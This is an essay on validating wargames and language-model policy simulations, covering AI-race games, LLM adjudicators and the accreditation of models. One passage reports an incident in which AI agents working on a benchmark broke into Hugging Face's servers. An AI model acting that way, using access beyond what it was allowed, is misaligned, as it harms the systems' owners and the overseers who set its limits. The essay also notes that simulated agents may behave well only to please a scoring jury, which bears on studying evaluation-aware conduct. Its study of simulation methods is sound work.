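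Sponsors can also ignore a useful result. Before the Battle of Midway in 1942, Japanese officers rehearsed their attack in a wargame. Historians have criticised the umpires for reviving a carrier that American bombers had sunk in the game, but Rubel defends them because the hit came from a very improbable roll. The planners' worse mistake was to ignore a question about what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese fleet during its raid. They didn't even add more searches in the direction an ambush would come from, and American carriers ambushed the fleet in the real battle.

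Rubel concludes that games can produce "valid-looking garbage" when their design, play and analysis lack discipline. The remedies include using a sponsor or analyst with no stake in the outcome and giving leaders the results before their own staff can edit them.

### How games fail, and who pays for them

*Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004) examines one part of a game at a time for failures. The examples below apply some of its categories to the invented race.

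| Part of the game | Failure | Example in the AI race |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | The design leads to a predetermined outcome | The sponsor sets the finish line far enough away for Birch to catch up |
| Scenario | It ends too soon or leaves out realistic options | The race stops after a year, or Alder can't seek government help too |
| Models | Umpires use a model outside the conditions it was built for | The growth rate comes from years when people did all the research |
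| Control | Umpires bend the rules without recording it | Birch's data centres open early so that the game can finish on time |
| Analysis | The sponsor rejects unwelcome conclusions or declares the idea proven | The report announces that the game "validated" public computing power |

Umpires sometimes have to assume a capability that doesn't exist yet, which is reasonable if they write the assumption down. Assumptions nobody knows about are more dangerous. In an essay appended to the paper, Rubel recalls a student game that used a computer program to decide air battles. After the air commanders complained repeatedly about the results, the staff investigated and found that the program made tactical aircraft only 25% effective at night, a figure that predated modern night-vision equipment. A language model's rulings could depend on a similarly outdated assumption about AI progress, and nobody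 could find it by reading the code.

Sponsors can control a wargame's result without changing its rules. They can do the planning and evaluation beforehand, choose the participants and moderators, and leave the players with nothing to do but talk. The report may then present the discussion as a demonstration, although no events were played out. Rubel thought this problem probably couldn't be cured while careers and large procurement budgets were at stake, and he proposed an inspector general for wargames.

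A game run for such a sponsor could still pass the paper's own test of quality. Weuve and colleagues call a game healthy if it meets its objectives, and one possible objective is to win support for a doctrine. They acknowledge that a game can be healthy in this sense and still do harm.

Nearly two decades later, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found the same conflict of interest in its review of Pentagon wargaming, *Defense Analysis* (GAO, 2023). Officials told the auditors that contractors have a financial incentive to produce results that please the sponsor. One military command suspected that an aerospace contractor had used a wargame to promote systems it was selling. Internal teams can also be reluctant to embarrass their superiors. An AI company that paid for a simulation of a law it opposed would have a similar conflict.

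GAO found no single quality standard for wargames. Defence organisations used 10 frameworks, which shared 13 principles on design, conduct, documentation and analysis. The principles allow very different kinds of adjudication, from panels of experts to tables of probabilities. Experts can lack the knowledge they need to adjudicate. In one game, a research centre couldn't properly judge the players' moves because it didn't know about certain underwater capabilities. GAO also found that organisations struggled to get data from one another's games and that the armed services had no standard training for wargamers.

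The department agreed with all 10 of the report's recommendations, but GAO lists only three as implemented. The Navy, Air Force and Space Force have set standard education or qualification requirements for wargamers, and the Naval War College introduced a two-week course in 2026. The seven open recommendations include assessing the risks of using outside providers, such as conflicts of interest, and making data easier to share. As of December 2025, the department had given no update on either.

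### What 43 games about an AI race can show

Intelligence Rising applies these methods to AI policy. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* covers 43 of its games between September 2020 and July 2024, with almost 200 hours of play. Four or more teams represent governments and technology companies. In each turn, a team divides up its research effort and chooses up to two policy actions, which it can describe in its own words. No team sees the others' choices until all have committed, and a facilitator then decides what happens.

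Most games had 8 to 12 players, although five games at effective altruism conferences had 20 to 60. At least 39 of the 43 games included some people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Facilitators completed a documentation form for only 17 games. For the study, each of the three lead facilitators listed what they had learned, and a colleague who hadn't run any of the games helped them group their answers.

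They identified twelve recurring patterns. Espionage and cyberattacks were widespread. Companies emphasised safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Several teams often reached the most advanced level of AI at about the same time. Disruptions to the chip supply slowed progress without stopping it. Good outcomes almost always required rivals to cooperate, which they usually did only after governments stepped in.

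Some of these patterns may come from the design or the facilitators. The game used dice and numerical scores for resources such as money and military power, but facilitators still had to judge, for example, whether a government could nationalise a company or how safe an advanced AI system was, and they didn't all do this in the same way. The designers also made AI progress faster than their own median forecast, partly to make players consider faster progress. They later found this speed surprisingly accurate, but the games are not evidence for that speed.

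The paper lists other limits. The same three people helped design the game, ran it and wrote up the results. They also exchanged lessons between games, so their recollections aren't independent. Almost every game had a team that championed AI safety, which may reflect the players' own concerns. Small start-ups had no role beyond occasional shocks, although they have produced some of the most innovative AI.

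By Rubel's standard, these games are useful for discovering possibilities. Players were often shocked to learn late in the game that a rival had stolen their model. Seeing this happen in a game could prompt a legislator to check a bill's security requirements, but the games can't show how likely such a theft is in reality.

### Language models as umpires

A language model can give rulings in thousands of runs, which makes the simulation cheaper but can also repeat the same bias across them. Human facilitators' rulings vary more because facilitators get tired, change their minds or hand over to colleagues. The damage from a repeated bias depends on whether the rulings affect the game or only its score.

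*I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* separates adjudication from scoring. Its reactive Game Master decides what happens when simulated officials act. A different model, Gemini 3 Flash, then checks segments of the transcripts for corruption. Since this judge can't influence the officials, researchers can rescore the same transcripts with different instructions or a different judge.

The paper also compares the judge's verdicts with human ones. At least three annotators read each of 200 randomly chosen segments without seeing the judge's verdict. The human majority agreed with the judge on 82% of the segments it flagged as corrupt. The judge flagged 74% of the segments that the majority considered corrupt. The paper concludes that its corruption rates are slightly too low.

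That conclusion is safer for segments than for whole runs. The study counts a run as a failure if one segment crosses its thresholds, so the judge's false alarms can add up. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of clean segments, a run of 100 clean segments would have a 63% chance of counting as a failure. The study's severity and confidence thresholds should reduce this risk, but the human check doesn't measure it. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of whether annotators could see which type of government they were reading about.

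The check doesn't cover the Game Master, and an adjudicator can influence a result without being instructed to favour it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents had at least one failure in 80% of runs under a federal government and 10% under a socialist one. The paper acknowledges that the way the Game Master passes on messages and resolves disputes may partly explain its findings about government structure.

A three-tier jury gives language models more control. In a simulated AI race with this design, one panel reviews each company's reasoning and proposed moves before they take effect, and can send them back for revision. After the engine carries out the moves, a second panel scores the state of the world and each company's behaviour. A third panel then adjusts the governments' values, such as their tolerance of risk, for the next round.

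Taking the median of each panel's answers protects against one eccentric juror but not against a view that most of them share. Limiting how far the governments' values can move in a round slows the effect of a bias but doesn't remove it. Because the panels' decisions affect later rounds, researchers who replace the jury have to run the race again rather than rescore the old transcripts.

The scoring creates another problem, because companies that know their score depends partly on the jury's opinion of their behaviour may behave well to please the jury. Such a race can't show that companies would restrain themselves under competition, since the scoring rule rewards restraint. Using the same model families as players and jurors may also bias the scores, as research cited by Epstein found that language models tend to favour their own text. The corruption study's design is better for measuring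 behaviour because the players never receive the judge's score. A jury that checks moves against explicit rules can still be useful if researchers record what it rejects.

### The same dice, different judges

Epstein measured how much rulings change when the adjudicator changes. The study used nine scripted games about a July 2026 incident in which AI agents working on an OpenAI benchmark broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For each of the games' 378 player actions, the player stated the action's odds of success, the adjudicator turned those odds into a target number, and a roll of a 20-sided die determined whether the action succeeded.

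Epstein kept every action and die roll the same and changed only the method of setting the target. The methods were a fixed formula, a language model that adjusted the formula's target, a language model that set its own target, and a panel of four models. In one case, a player claimed a 60% chance and the die showed 10. The formula set a target of 9 and added 2 to the roll for the strength of the argument, so the action succeeded. Gemini 3.1 Pro, setting its own target, chose 12 and added nothing, so the same action failed.

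The table shows how many outcomes changed when the same model ruled again or a different model took over.

| Change | Model adjusts the formula's target | Model sets its own target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 rules again | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro rules again | 6.1% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro replaces Claude Opus 5 | 7.7% | 17.5% |

Starting from a given number was always likely to make a model more consistent. Without a formula to supply that number, repeated runs of the same model gave different results almost as often as runs of different models did. Two equally noisy models would show this pattern even if there were no real difference between them. Under either method, replacing the model changed outcomes only about three percentage points more often than rerunning the same one, and nine games are too few to confirm even that difference.

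Averages can hide these changes. The panel reversed 40 of the formula's 378 outcomes but raised the number of successes by only 8, from 271 to 279, so it must have turned 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. Disagreement within the panel did not predict which outcomes would change, and no model abstained because of uncertainty in any of the 1,511 individual rulings.

This matters more when a finding depends on few rulings. In the original exercise, the next generation of AI agents resumed its predecessors' work in six of nine games. With the panel as adjudicator, it did so in all nine. This finding depended on only 15 rulings, and it also changed whenever Epstein asked the same model to rule again. The finding that the players adopted a condition on releasing future agents depended on 190 rulings. It held in all nine games under every adjudicator, except in one repeat,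 when it held in eight.

These results don't show which adjudicator was right, because no human experts ruled on the same actions. The formula is consistent but may be inaccurate. It gave actions an average success rate of 74%, although the players claimed only 59%, and it rewards players who exaggerate their odds. The replays also kept all later moves fixed, whereas live players would have responded to a changed ruling. Epstein runs a consultancy that designs wargames and could benefit from wider use of these methods.

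Epstein proposes that every study with an AI judge publish an adjudication statement. It would describe the method, the exact model and settings, and the judge's instructions. It would also report how often judges agree, how much of the result depends on the judge, what a human audit found, how many rulings support each conclusion, and how often the same judge rules differently when given the same case again. Epstein's own statement is incomplete because the study didn't record the exact model versions or settings and hasn't yet had a human audit.

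### How to check an adjudicator

Suppose the laboratories in the licensing simulation plan 100 unsafe training runs. After the licence takes effect, they abandon 50 and ask for exemptions for the rest. An adjudicator who grants 80% of the requests allows 40 unsafe runs, so the licence seems to prevent 60% of the planned runs. An adjudicator who grants 20% allows 10, so the licence seems to prevent 90%.

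Blind review by human experts can show whether a model adjudicator is more lenient or stricter than they are. At least two people who know the field should rule on the same requests with the same information the model had, but without seeing its decision or who eventually won. They should review every ruling on which a main finding depends, if there are few enough, and a random sample of the others. The sample needs to be reasonably large, because even if a reviewer agrees with the model on 32 of 40 rulings, the 95% confidence interval for the agreement rate is about 65% to 90%.

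The agreement rate also needs a correction for chance. If the model and the expert each grant 80% of requests at random, they will agree 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the same formula as assortativity in the social network experiment. With observed agreement of 80%, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, far below the value of 1 for perfect agreement. If the experts agree much more often with each other than with the model, the model's rulings need improvement. If the experts can't agree with each other either, replacing the model won't help, and the researchers should treat the disputed question as an assumption to vary.

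Researchers should also rerun the original adjudicator before trying a different model, so that they don't mistake the original's inconsistency between runs for a difference between models. Replaying saved decisions through the new adjudicator shows how many rulings change. Rerunning the whole simulation with it shows whether the policy conclusion still holds when the agents can respond to the new rulings.

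The safest way to limit an adjudicator's influence is to give it less to decide. The engine can calculate money, computing power and deadlines, and check whether a training run is above the legal threshold. Fixed rules can still be wrong, like the one in Payne's nuclear games that rewarded escalation, but readers can inspect them and researchers can change them one at a time. In the race between Alder and Birch, the takeoff speed should be a fixed rule. Researchers could then try growth rates between the two adjudicators' choices, and would find that both laboratories reach the finish in the same round if the rate is 15% or 20% a round.

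## A validation worked through: simulating the market for AI benchmarks

Researchers who replace the adjudicator's judgement with fixed rules still have to show that the rules and the agents support their conclusion. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, from October 2026, is a good case to work through because it reports an unusually long list of checks. It simulates AI companies competing for customers, money and high scores on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI models, and examines what changes when the organisation running a benchmark keeps its questions private.

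The usual argument for private questions is that a model may have seen the public ones in training. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) measured this effect for part of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. It compared 20 models' scores on the public questions with their scores on new questions that were indistinguishable from the originals on four tests. Some models scored up to 16 percentage points higher on the public questions.

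Private questions should therefore make scores a better guide to how useful a model is. In the simulation, they did so on 10 of 13 benchmarks but made scores a worse guide on the other three.

### Six companies, 13 benchmarks and 40 months

The simulated market has six AI companies, an organisation that runs the benchmarks, a news outlet, a regulator, four types of funder, and customers in 51 groups. The companies have invented names but resemble real ones such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Each simulated company has a capability between 0 and 1 in six areas: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication, and agentic work (multi-step tasks that involve using tools).

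A run lasts 40 rounds of one month each. In each round, the companies first set their budgets, and the engine updates their capabilities. The benchmark organisation then publishes scores, accidents may happen, and the news outlet reports on the month. Finally, customers switch companies or stay, the regulator decides whether to intervene, and funders distribute money.

Language models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.6, make the decisions of the companies, the regulator and the funders. A company agent reads its scores, its market share and recent news. It then uses a five-point scale, from "much less" to "much more", to adjust its spending on research, safety and product and to choose which benchmarks to prioritise. Coded rules control the customers, the news outlet and the benchmark organisation. They also turn spending into capability and update each company's beliefs about what a benchmark rewards.

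Four benchmarks exist at the start, and the other nine arrive during the run. Each one assigns weights to the six capabilities, and these weights are hidden from every agent. Clinical Reasoning, for example, puts 65% of its weight on knowledge and 20% on reasoning. A company's score is the weighted average of its capabilities plus random noise, and its published score never falls.

Customers' satisfaction is also a weighted average of capabilities, but the weights represent what they need from a model. For each benchmark, the researchers subtract satisfaction from the score to get a gap, and the customers whose needs most resemble what the benchmark tests count the most. The gap is positive when the score overstates what customers get from a model and negative when it understates it.

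The main comparison is between a market where all 13 benchmarks are public and one where all are private. A private benchmark reports its scores only every three months, and its weights differ from those of the public version. Making the benchmarks private moved the gap closer to zero on 10 of them and further from zero on Instruction Following, Clinical Reasoning and Legal Reasoning. Each of those three gaps widened in all 10 runs with Sonnet agents.

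### How a score can rise when ability doesn't

Suppose a company has a capability of 0.7 in reasoning and 0.5 in knowledge, and a medical benchmark tests only these two. The public version has weights of 0.35 for reasoning and 0.65 for knowledge, so the company scores

0.35 × 0.7 + 0.65 × 0.5 = 0.57.

The private questions happen to need a little more reasoning, with weights of 0.45 and 0.55. The score becomes

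0.45 × 0.7 + 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.59.

The company has gained 0.02 without improving at anything. In general, the change in score is the sum, over all capabilities, of

capability × (private weight − public weight).

Here that is 0.7 × 0.10 − 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.02. If the company were equally good at both skills, the two terms would cancel and changing the weights would have no effect.

Whether the gap widens also depends on the customers. Doctors whose needs are 25% reasoning and 75% knowledge have a satisfaction of 0.55, so the gap grows from 0.02 to 0.04 and the private benchmark becomes a worse guide for them. Medical researchers whose needs are 60% reasoning and 40% knowledge have a satisfaction of 0.62, so the gap shrinks from −0.05 to −0.03 and the same benchmark becomes a better guide for them.

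Something similar to the doctors' case happens on the simulated Clinical Reasoning benchmark. The 13 benchmarks together put about 26% of their weight on reasoning and 16% on knowledge. Companies direct most of their research towards what benchmarks reward, so their models become better at reasoning than at knowledge. The private version of Clinical Reasoning moves some weight from knowledge to reasoning, so scores rise while satisfaction stays the same.

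The paper concludes that a gap widens when private weights move credit towards the companies' strongest capabilities. This conclusion is incomplete, because the same move shrinks a gap that starts well below zero, as it does for the medical researchers. The paper includes this condition in its discussion of limitations.

### Replacing the language models with rules

The researchers also ran a baseline in which coded rules replaced every language model. Each rule-based company starts from last month's budget and adjusts it. After a critical accident, for example, a company moves 12 percentage points of its budget from research to safety, and the shift then fades. If a company has lost more than two percentage points of market share in three months, it moves three points of its budget from research to product. These companies have no information about which benchmarks are private, and they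 never change which ones they prioritise.

If a finding disappears when the agents follow rules instead of using a language model, it may come from the prompts or from something the models learned in training. A run with the rules costs about a thousandth of the $1 to $2 that a run with Sonnet costs, so the researchers could afford 50 runs of each condition instead of 10.

The two versions agreed on whether the gap went up or down on 12 of the 13 benchmarks. They disagreed only on Adversarial Robustness, where both changes were close to zero. If the directions had been independent coin flips, the two versions would have agreed on at least 12 benchmarks about 0.2% of the time.

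But the directions aren't independent, because both versions calculate scores with the same code and weights. Agreement shows that the finding doesn't depend on language models reading the word "private" and changing their strategy. It can't show that real private benchmarks reward different skills from public ones, because the researchers built that difference into both versions.

### A version with the supposed cause removed

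A null condition keeps everything in an experiment except the supposed cause. Here, the benchmarks still report privately, with the same delay and noise, but their weights match the public ones. If the change of weights causes the pattern, the pattern should disappear.

In the null condition, each benchmark's gap widened in 40% to 70% of runs, roughly what chance would produce. The most lopsided result among the rule-based runs was for Instruction Following, whose gap widened in 34 of 50. If the 13 benchmarks were independent, at least one would show a result that lopsided or more, in either direction, by chance about 18% of the time. When the weights changed, the three exceptional gaps widened in 96% to 100% of the rule-based runs.

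The researchers also tried an intermediate condition with a smaller change in the weights. Each benchmark's gap moved steadily in one direction as the change grew, which adds to the strong evidence that the weights cause the pattern in the simulation. But the null condition can't show how large the difference in weights is on real benchmarks.

### Other language models

To test whether the result was specific to Sonnet, the researchers repeated each condition three times with Claude Opus 4.6, also made by Anthropic, and three times with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On the benchmarks with the largest gaps, all three models ordered the conditions the same way, with the gap widest under public questions and narrowest under private ones.

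The paper bases its claim of replication on those benchmarks, not on the three exceptions, which are the more surprising part of the finding. Three runs are also very few, since a gap that was equally likely to widen or shrink would move the same way in all three a quarter of the time. A new model changes only the agents' choices, so this check uses the same scoring code as the rule-based one.

### Scoring the same companies twice

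Private questions could change the gap either because the same capabilities receive different scores or because companies develop different capabilities. To separate these effects, the researchers took the companies' capabilities at the end of the rule-based runs and scored them with both sets of weights. This rescoring reproduced the direction of the change on all 13 benchmarks and accounted for 93% to 96% of its size. On 11 benchmarks, any effect of privacy on capabilities was too small to distinguish from zero.

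This makes one statement in the paper's conclusion misleading. The researchers write that they change one choice by the evaluator and let the companies respond, and that "the response creates the result". The companies do respond to the benchmarks over 40 months by getting better at what the benchmarks reward, but almost equally whether the questions are public or private. Their response to the switch itself hardly matters, at least in the rule-based version. The researchers haven't done the same calculation for the language-model runs, where that response might matter more.

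Simulating the 40 months is still necessary. When applied to the companies' starting capabilities, the formula gave the wrong direction on 3 of the 13 benchmarks, including Clinical Reasoning and Instruction Following.

Another calculation seems to contradict this, suggesting that running the simulation adds almost nothing. The researchers accept that it doesn't measure what the 40 months contribute. They used a regression to predict final capabilities from the starting capabilities and budgets, then put the predictions into the formula. This explained 97.4% of the variation in the changes, compared with 97.6% with the actual final capabilities. But most of the variation is between benchmarks, and both calculations use the same weights for each benchmark, so both will predict a large change in a benchmark's score if its weights change a lot.

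### Rating the assumptions

The paper rates 12 assumptions behind the finding. It calls an assumption *calibrated* if the researchers fitted it to outside data, *anchored* if data or earlier research support its general shape, and *stipulated* if they chose it for a stated reason but without direct evidence. The table shows six of the 12.

| Assumption | Rating | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Private benchmarks report every three months | Calibrated | How often eight leading laboratories improved their best scores on 20 benchmarks |
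| Companies' starting capabilities | Anchored | Benchmark results from 2023 |
| What customers need | Main needs anchored, exact weights stipulated | Evidence on how different professions use AI |
| How private weights differ from public ones | Target size anchored, direction stipulated | Score inflation on public questions, and correlations between related benchmarks |
| What each public benchmark rewards | Stipulated | The researchers' judgement, guided by a similar real benchmark |
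| A score is a weighted average of capabilities | Stipulated | It keeps the formula for the change in score exact |

Such a list is more useful than a general statement that the parameters are realistic, because a reader can compare each assumption's rating with its importance to the result. Here the comparison is unfavourable, because the weights cause the finding and the researchers wrote both the public and the private ones by hand. The only fully calibrated assumption is the reporting delay, which the null condition rules out as the cause.

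The anchor for the private weights is also weaker than it sounds. *Benchmark Inflation* measured how much lower models score on new questions of the same kind, and the drop occurs mostly because the models have seen the old ones. It isn't evidence that private questions reward a different mix of skills. The researchers convert the drop into an equivalent change of weights, and they acknowledge that this one setting combines memorisation, training aimed at the test's format, and private questions that do test something else.

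Memorising public questions can only raise a public score relative to a private one, while a change of weights can move the score either way. If memorisation explains most of the difference between real public and private scores, going private should rarely produce the undeserved credit seen on Clinical Reasoning.

### Assumptions that every check shares

Each check changes part of the simulation but keeps the same scoring system. In that system, a public score depends only on real capability and noise, so memorised answers cannot raise it. The narrower gaps on 10 benchmarks come from the same arithmetic as the three wider ones, so they are not evidence that private questions prevent cheating.

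The researchers could also have shifted the hand-written weights in the opposite direction. In the invented medical example, private weights of 0.25 for reasoning and 0.75 for knowledge would have lowered the score from 0.57 to 0.55 and closed the doctors' gap completely. The simulation does not determine whether private medical questions need more or less reasoning than public ones, so the count of 10 and three partly reflects 13 choices the researchers made.

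The researchers also assigned the customers' needs, which affect the result. When they measured the gap only for customers who care most about safety, the result changed on four of the 13 benchmarks. The gap now widened on Coding Evaluation, General Capability and Hard Coding, and shrank on Instruction Following.

The results also depend on which benchmarks are in the collection. The researchers ran the rule-based version 30 times with each of nine collections. The gaps on Clinical and Legal Reasoning never widened when the starting benchmarks included a test of expert knowledge, presumably because companies then had more reason to invest in knowledge. Only the gap on Instruction Following widened in every run of every collection, which makes it the most robust of the three exceptions.

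Nobody compared any of this with a real market. The researchers say they couldn't, because nobody can observe a company's true capabilities or what would have happened if every benchmark had been private. In the style of pattern-oriented modelling, they list five patterns that the simulation reproduces, but they designed it to produce three of them and don't claim that the other two match anything in the real world.

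They also limit their claims accordingly, judging the simulation on the direction and order of effects, not their size, and calling it a generator of hypotheses. The validation is very good by the standards for an exploratory probe, because it identifies the cause of the pattern inside the simulation and the conditions under which the pattern changes. But a health regulator couldn't use it to argue that medical benchmarks should be public.

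### What the language models add

For this finding, the language models add almost nothing that simple rules don't provide, partly because they control little of what matters. The engine averages each company's budget over three months, updates its beliefs about benchmarks by a fixed rule, and sets its research direction, with 80% of the weight on what benchmarks seem to reward and 20% on what customers want. These rules would make it hard for even a brilliant strategist to take a company in an unusual direction.

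The agents did notice the private benchmarks. Sonnet and Opus mentioned features such as the reporting delay in about 32% of their monthly plans, and GPT-5.5 did so in about 14%. When scores stayed flat, agents often explained that recent investments hadn't shown up yet and decided not to overreact. This reasoning is sensible, but the rule-based companies produced nearly the same gaps without it.

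The agents' reactions to news were less consistent. In one run, the researchers announced in month 25 that an open-source rival had nearly matched the leaders at a tenth of the usual training cost. The agents discussed the news, and four of the five other companies raised research spending by 3 to 9 percentage points. In three further runs, the changes ranged from a cut of 8 points to a rise of 4. An analyst who saw only the first run might report that cheap competition makes companies invest more in research.

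The type of agent may matter more for other questions. In a second experiment, the benchmark organisation sold companies extra attempts at its tests and early access to new ones. The market became more concentrated with rule-based agents and less concentrated with language-model agents. But there were only two language-model runs, and both would have shown a decrease a quarter of the time if increases and decreases were equally likely. The increase across the 30 rule-based runs wasn't statistically significant (*p* ≈ 0.20).

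Even if more runs confirmed the disagreement, they wouldn't show which agents caused it, because the researchers replaced the companies, the regulator and the funders all at once. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) changes only one decision. It takes a segregation model like Schelling's and lets a language model decide only when agents move, so any difference must come from that decision. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) compares language models with rule-based agents in a sustainability game, partly to see whether simple rules can account for the models' behaviour. The benchmark researchers could let language models run only the companies, then only the funders, and see when the market becomes less concentrated.

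Until then, the rule-based version is the better source for the finding about private questions. It has five times as many runs, and anyone can read the rules. Language models would be more useful if the simulated companies had options that are hard to code, such as guessing what the private questions test and training for them. The prompts, which the researchers audited against the PIMMUR principles, describe private benchmarks neutrally and never suggest this. Real companies could think of it themselves, and the researchers acknowledge that such attempts could change which gaps widen.

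### How to test the finding on real benchmarks

The most important missing measurement is whether the private questions on real benchmarks reward different skills from the public ones. On some benchmarks they probably don't. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) divided 1,000 tasks at random into public and private halves, so the two halves should test much the same skills. On *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, the public and private questions gave almost the same ability estimates for 47 model configurations (correlation about 0.97). Both benchmarks resemble the null condition, so the simulation gives no reason to expect that keeping their questions private would widen the gap.

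Other benchmarks show larger differences. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) describes a competition with hidden tests of planning and execution. Planning scores averaged 11.3 points lower on the hidden test than on the public one. Average execution scores hardly changed, but a team's public score didn't predict its hidden score (a correlation of −0.13), although 13 teams are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. The results also can't show whether the hidden tests required a different mix of skills or teams tuned their entries too closely to the public test.

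To tell these apart, researchers could use models with a training cutoff before the public questions appeared. Any consistent difference in their results would then have to come from the questions themselves. Researchers could then use factor analysis, a statistical method, to estimate which abilities each set rewards, based on which questions the same models tend to get right. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, applied it to more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard and found one general ability that affects all the benchmarks, along with abilities specific to each. The general ability is a problem for the simulation's design, because changing the weights has little effect if most skills rise and fall together. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, found that developers often don't clearly define what their tests are meant to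 measure.

Measuring satisfaction is harder. In the simulation, scores and satisfaction are on the same scale, so the researchers can subtract one from the other. They can't do that with real data if, for example, a doctor rates a product four stars and the test score is 70%. General ratings of AI products aren't a good substitute. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of users, found no statistically significant difference in satisfaction between the top three chat platforms. It suggests that interface, price and style may matter more to users than small differences in test scores.

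A workable test would have doctors try several models on their own cases, through the same interface and without knowing which model is which. Researchers could then check whether the public or the private scores better predict the doctors' preferences. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) made part of this comparison for software agents. It reports correlations of 0.66 and −0.18 between differences in user satisfaction and differences in benchmark scores, so how well benchmarks predict satisfaction can vary a great deal.

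The simulation's explanation would gain support if private scores predicted user preferences less well on benchmarks whose private questions give more credit to skills that models already have but users don't especially need. If the public and private questions reward nearly the same skills, the formula will still be correct but have little relevance to real benchmarks.

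## Documentation, independent review and use by decision-makers

The researchers who built the benchmark simulation also decided which conclusions it could support. If a government wants to act on a simulation, someone other than its builders has to make that judgement. *[In]Credible Models* (2024), a study of agent-based models in policymaking, recommends a formal step called accreditation, in which an organisation decides whether a model is good enough for a stated use.

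The organisation can mistakenly reject a useful model or rely on a misleading one. As an example of the second mistake, the study cites a fishery model that overestimated how fast cod reproduce. Officials trusted it, which led to overfishing and the near-collapse of cod in the North Atlantic.

### Who checks the model and who signs

*[In]Credible Models* divides the work among three groups. The modellers verify and validate the model. Policy officials define the problem and remain responsible for the decision. An accreditation unit, independent of both, decides whether the evidence is sufficient.

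Before the modellers build anything, the unit writes an accreditation plan that lists the required tests and the result needed to pass each one. The modellers then write their own plan, which must include at least those tests, and update it with every result and change to the model. Because the unit sets the pass marks first, nobody can lower them after a disappointing result. At the end, the unit accredits all, part or none of the model.

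This framework draws on the US Coast Guard's 2006 rules, which assign each task to a named role. A programme manager appoints the developer and the person responsible for verification and validation. An accreditor writes the accreditation plan and assesses the model. An accreditation authority, whose seniority reflects the stakes, approves the plan. The process ends with a written decision on how people may use the model, and the chief of staff settles any disagreement. If the model later changes by more than an agreed amount, it needs new accreditation. This rule would be especially useful for LLM-agent simulations, because a company can replace the language model without any action by the ministry that uses it.

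The study works through an invented case about closing schools during the COVID-19 pandemic. An epidemiologist, a sociologist and an expert in agent-based modelling form the accreditation unit. Results from the accredited model suggest that lonely children might meet elsewhere and cancel out the benefit of closing schools, but officials close the schools anyway after considering other evidence. Accreditation allows them to use the model without obliging them to follow its results.

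For the licensing simulation, the unit would need experts in AI training, regulation and language-model agents. Many of the people who know how a frontier laboratory plans a training run work or have worked for one, so it could be hard to find members who are both expert and independent. The framework is also untested in a real policy project. The study cites an earlier review of agent-based models applied to policy since 2000, which found no mention of a public administration formally assessing a model's quality before using it.

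### How the risk determines the evidence

An accreditation unit needs a way to decide how demanding to be. Engineers who simulate medical devices use V&V 40, a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). *In silico trials*, a guide to simulation in medical regulation, describes the steps. The engineers first state the question they want to answer and the model's role in answering it (the "context of use"). They then assess the model risk and use it to set goals for verification and validation.

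Model risk depends on how much the model influences a decision, relative to other evidence, and on the consequences of a wrong decision. *Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models* explains that the required credibility rises with this risk. *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates* describes two uses of one model. In the first, the simulation is the only evidence that a modified plate is strong enough. In the second, engineers also test the new plates physically and rely mainly on those results. The model has far more influence in the first case, so it needs stronger evidence of its credibility.

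The goals can also differ between parts of the same project. *A Credibility Assessment Plan for an In Silico Model*, which concerns a model of tuberculosis treatment, sets a low goal for software quality assurance and a medium goal for the form of the model.

The table applies the rule to two invented uses of the licensing simulation.

| | Workshop prompt | Licensing threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How might laboratories get round the bill? | How much computing power should trigger the need for a licence? |
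| Role of the simulation | Officials read three transcripts before a discussion | Ministers adopt the threshold that slows the simulated race most |
| Influence | Low, because lawyers and engineers check every suggested loophole | High, because ministers have no other estimate |
| Cost of an error | A wasted afternoon | Dangerous training runs escape testing, or small firms wait months for needless permission |
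| Verification | The engine applies the bill's rules correctly | An independent team also rebuilds the simulation |
| Validation | An industry expert agrees that the moves are possible | The simulation has predicted responses to earlier rules, and its result survives changes of model, prompt and adjudicator |

The workshop could go ahead after a few days of checks, but the threshold probably couldn't, because there are too few earlier rules of this kind to test the simulation's predictions against. Slides about V&V 40 on the IMAG Wiki suggest redefining the context of use when a team can't achieve its plan. For example, the ministry could base the threshold on data about existing training runs and the cost of safety tests, and use the simulation only to look for ways around the threshold. A wrong threshold would still have serious consequences, but the simulation would have less influence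 on it.

A ministry could also understate the simulation's influence to avoid the stricter tests. One check would be to ask officials which threshold they favour before and after they see the simulation. If most move to the simulated figure, the simulation had a large influence, even if the briefing called it background.

The V&V 40 standard can't be used to decide what counts as good evidence about a language model. It is the basis for the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on medical device simulations, but that guidance covers only physics-based and mechanistic models. The guidance excludes standalone AI models, according to *FDA issues final guidance* in Healthcare Purchasing News.

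### The UK's rules for government analysis

The UK government applies a similar principle to all its analysis. The Government Analysis Function's *AQuA Book* (2025), which replaced a 2015 edition, defines four roles. A commissioner requests the analysis and accepts it as fit for purpose. An analyst does the work and the first checks. An assurer reviews those checks, does more if necessary and reports any errors. An approver scrutinises the work of both and confirms that the checks were adequate. One person can hold several roles in a small project, but the analyst and the assurer must be different people.

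Checking should be proportionate to the risk. More is needed when a method is new or complex, the result will have a large effect on the public, or a decision depends heavily on one piece of analysis. All three apply to the invented threshold. If the risk of an error is high, officials have to consider further checks and, if those aren't possible, abandoning the analysis. If they still need to go ahead, the commissioner should fully understand the risk.

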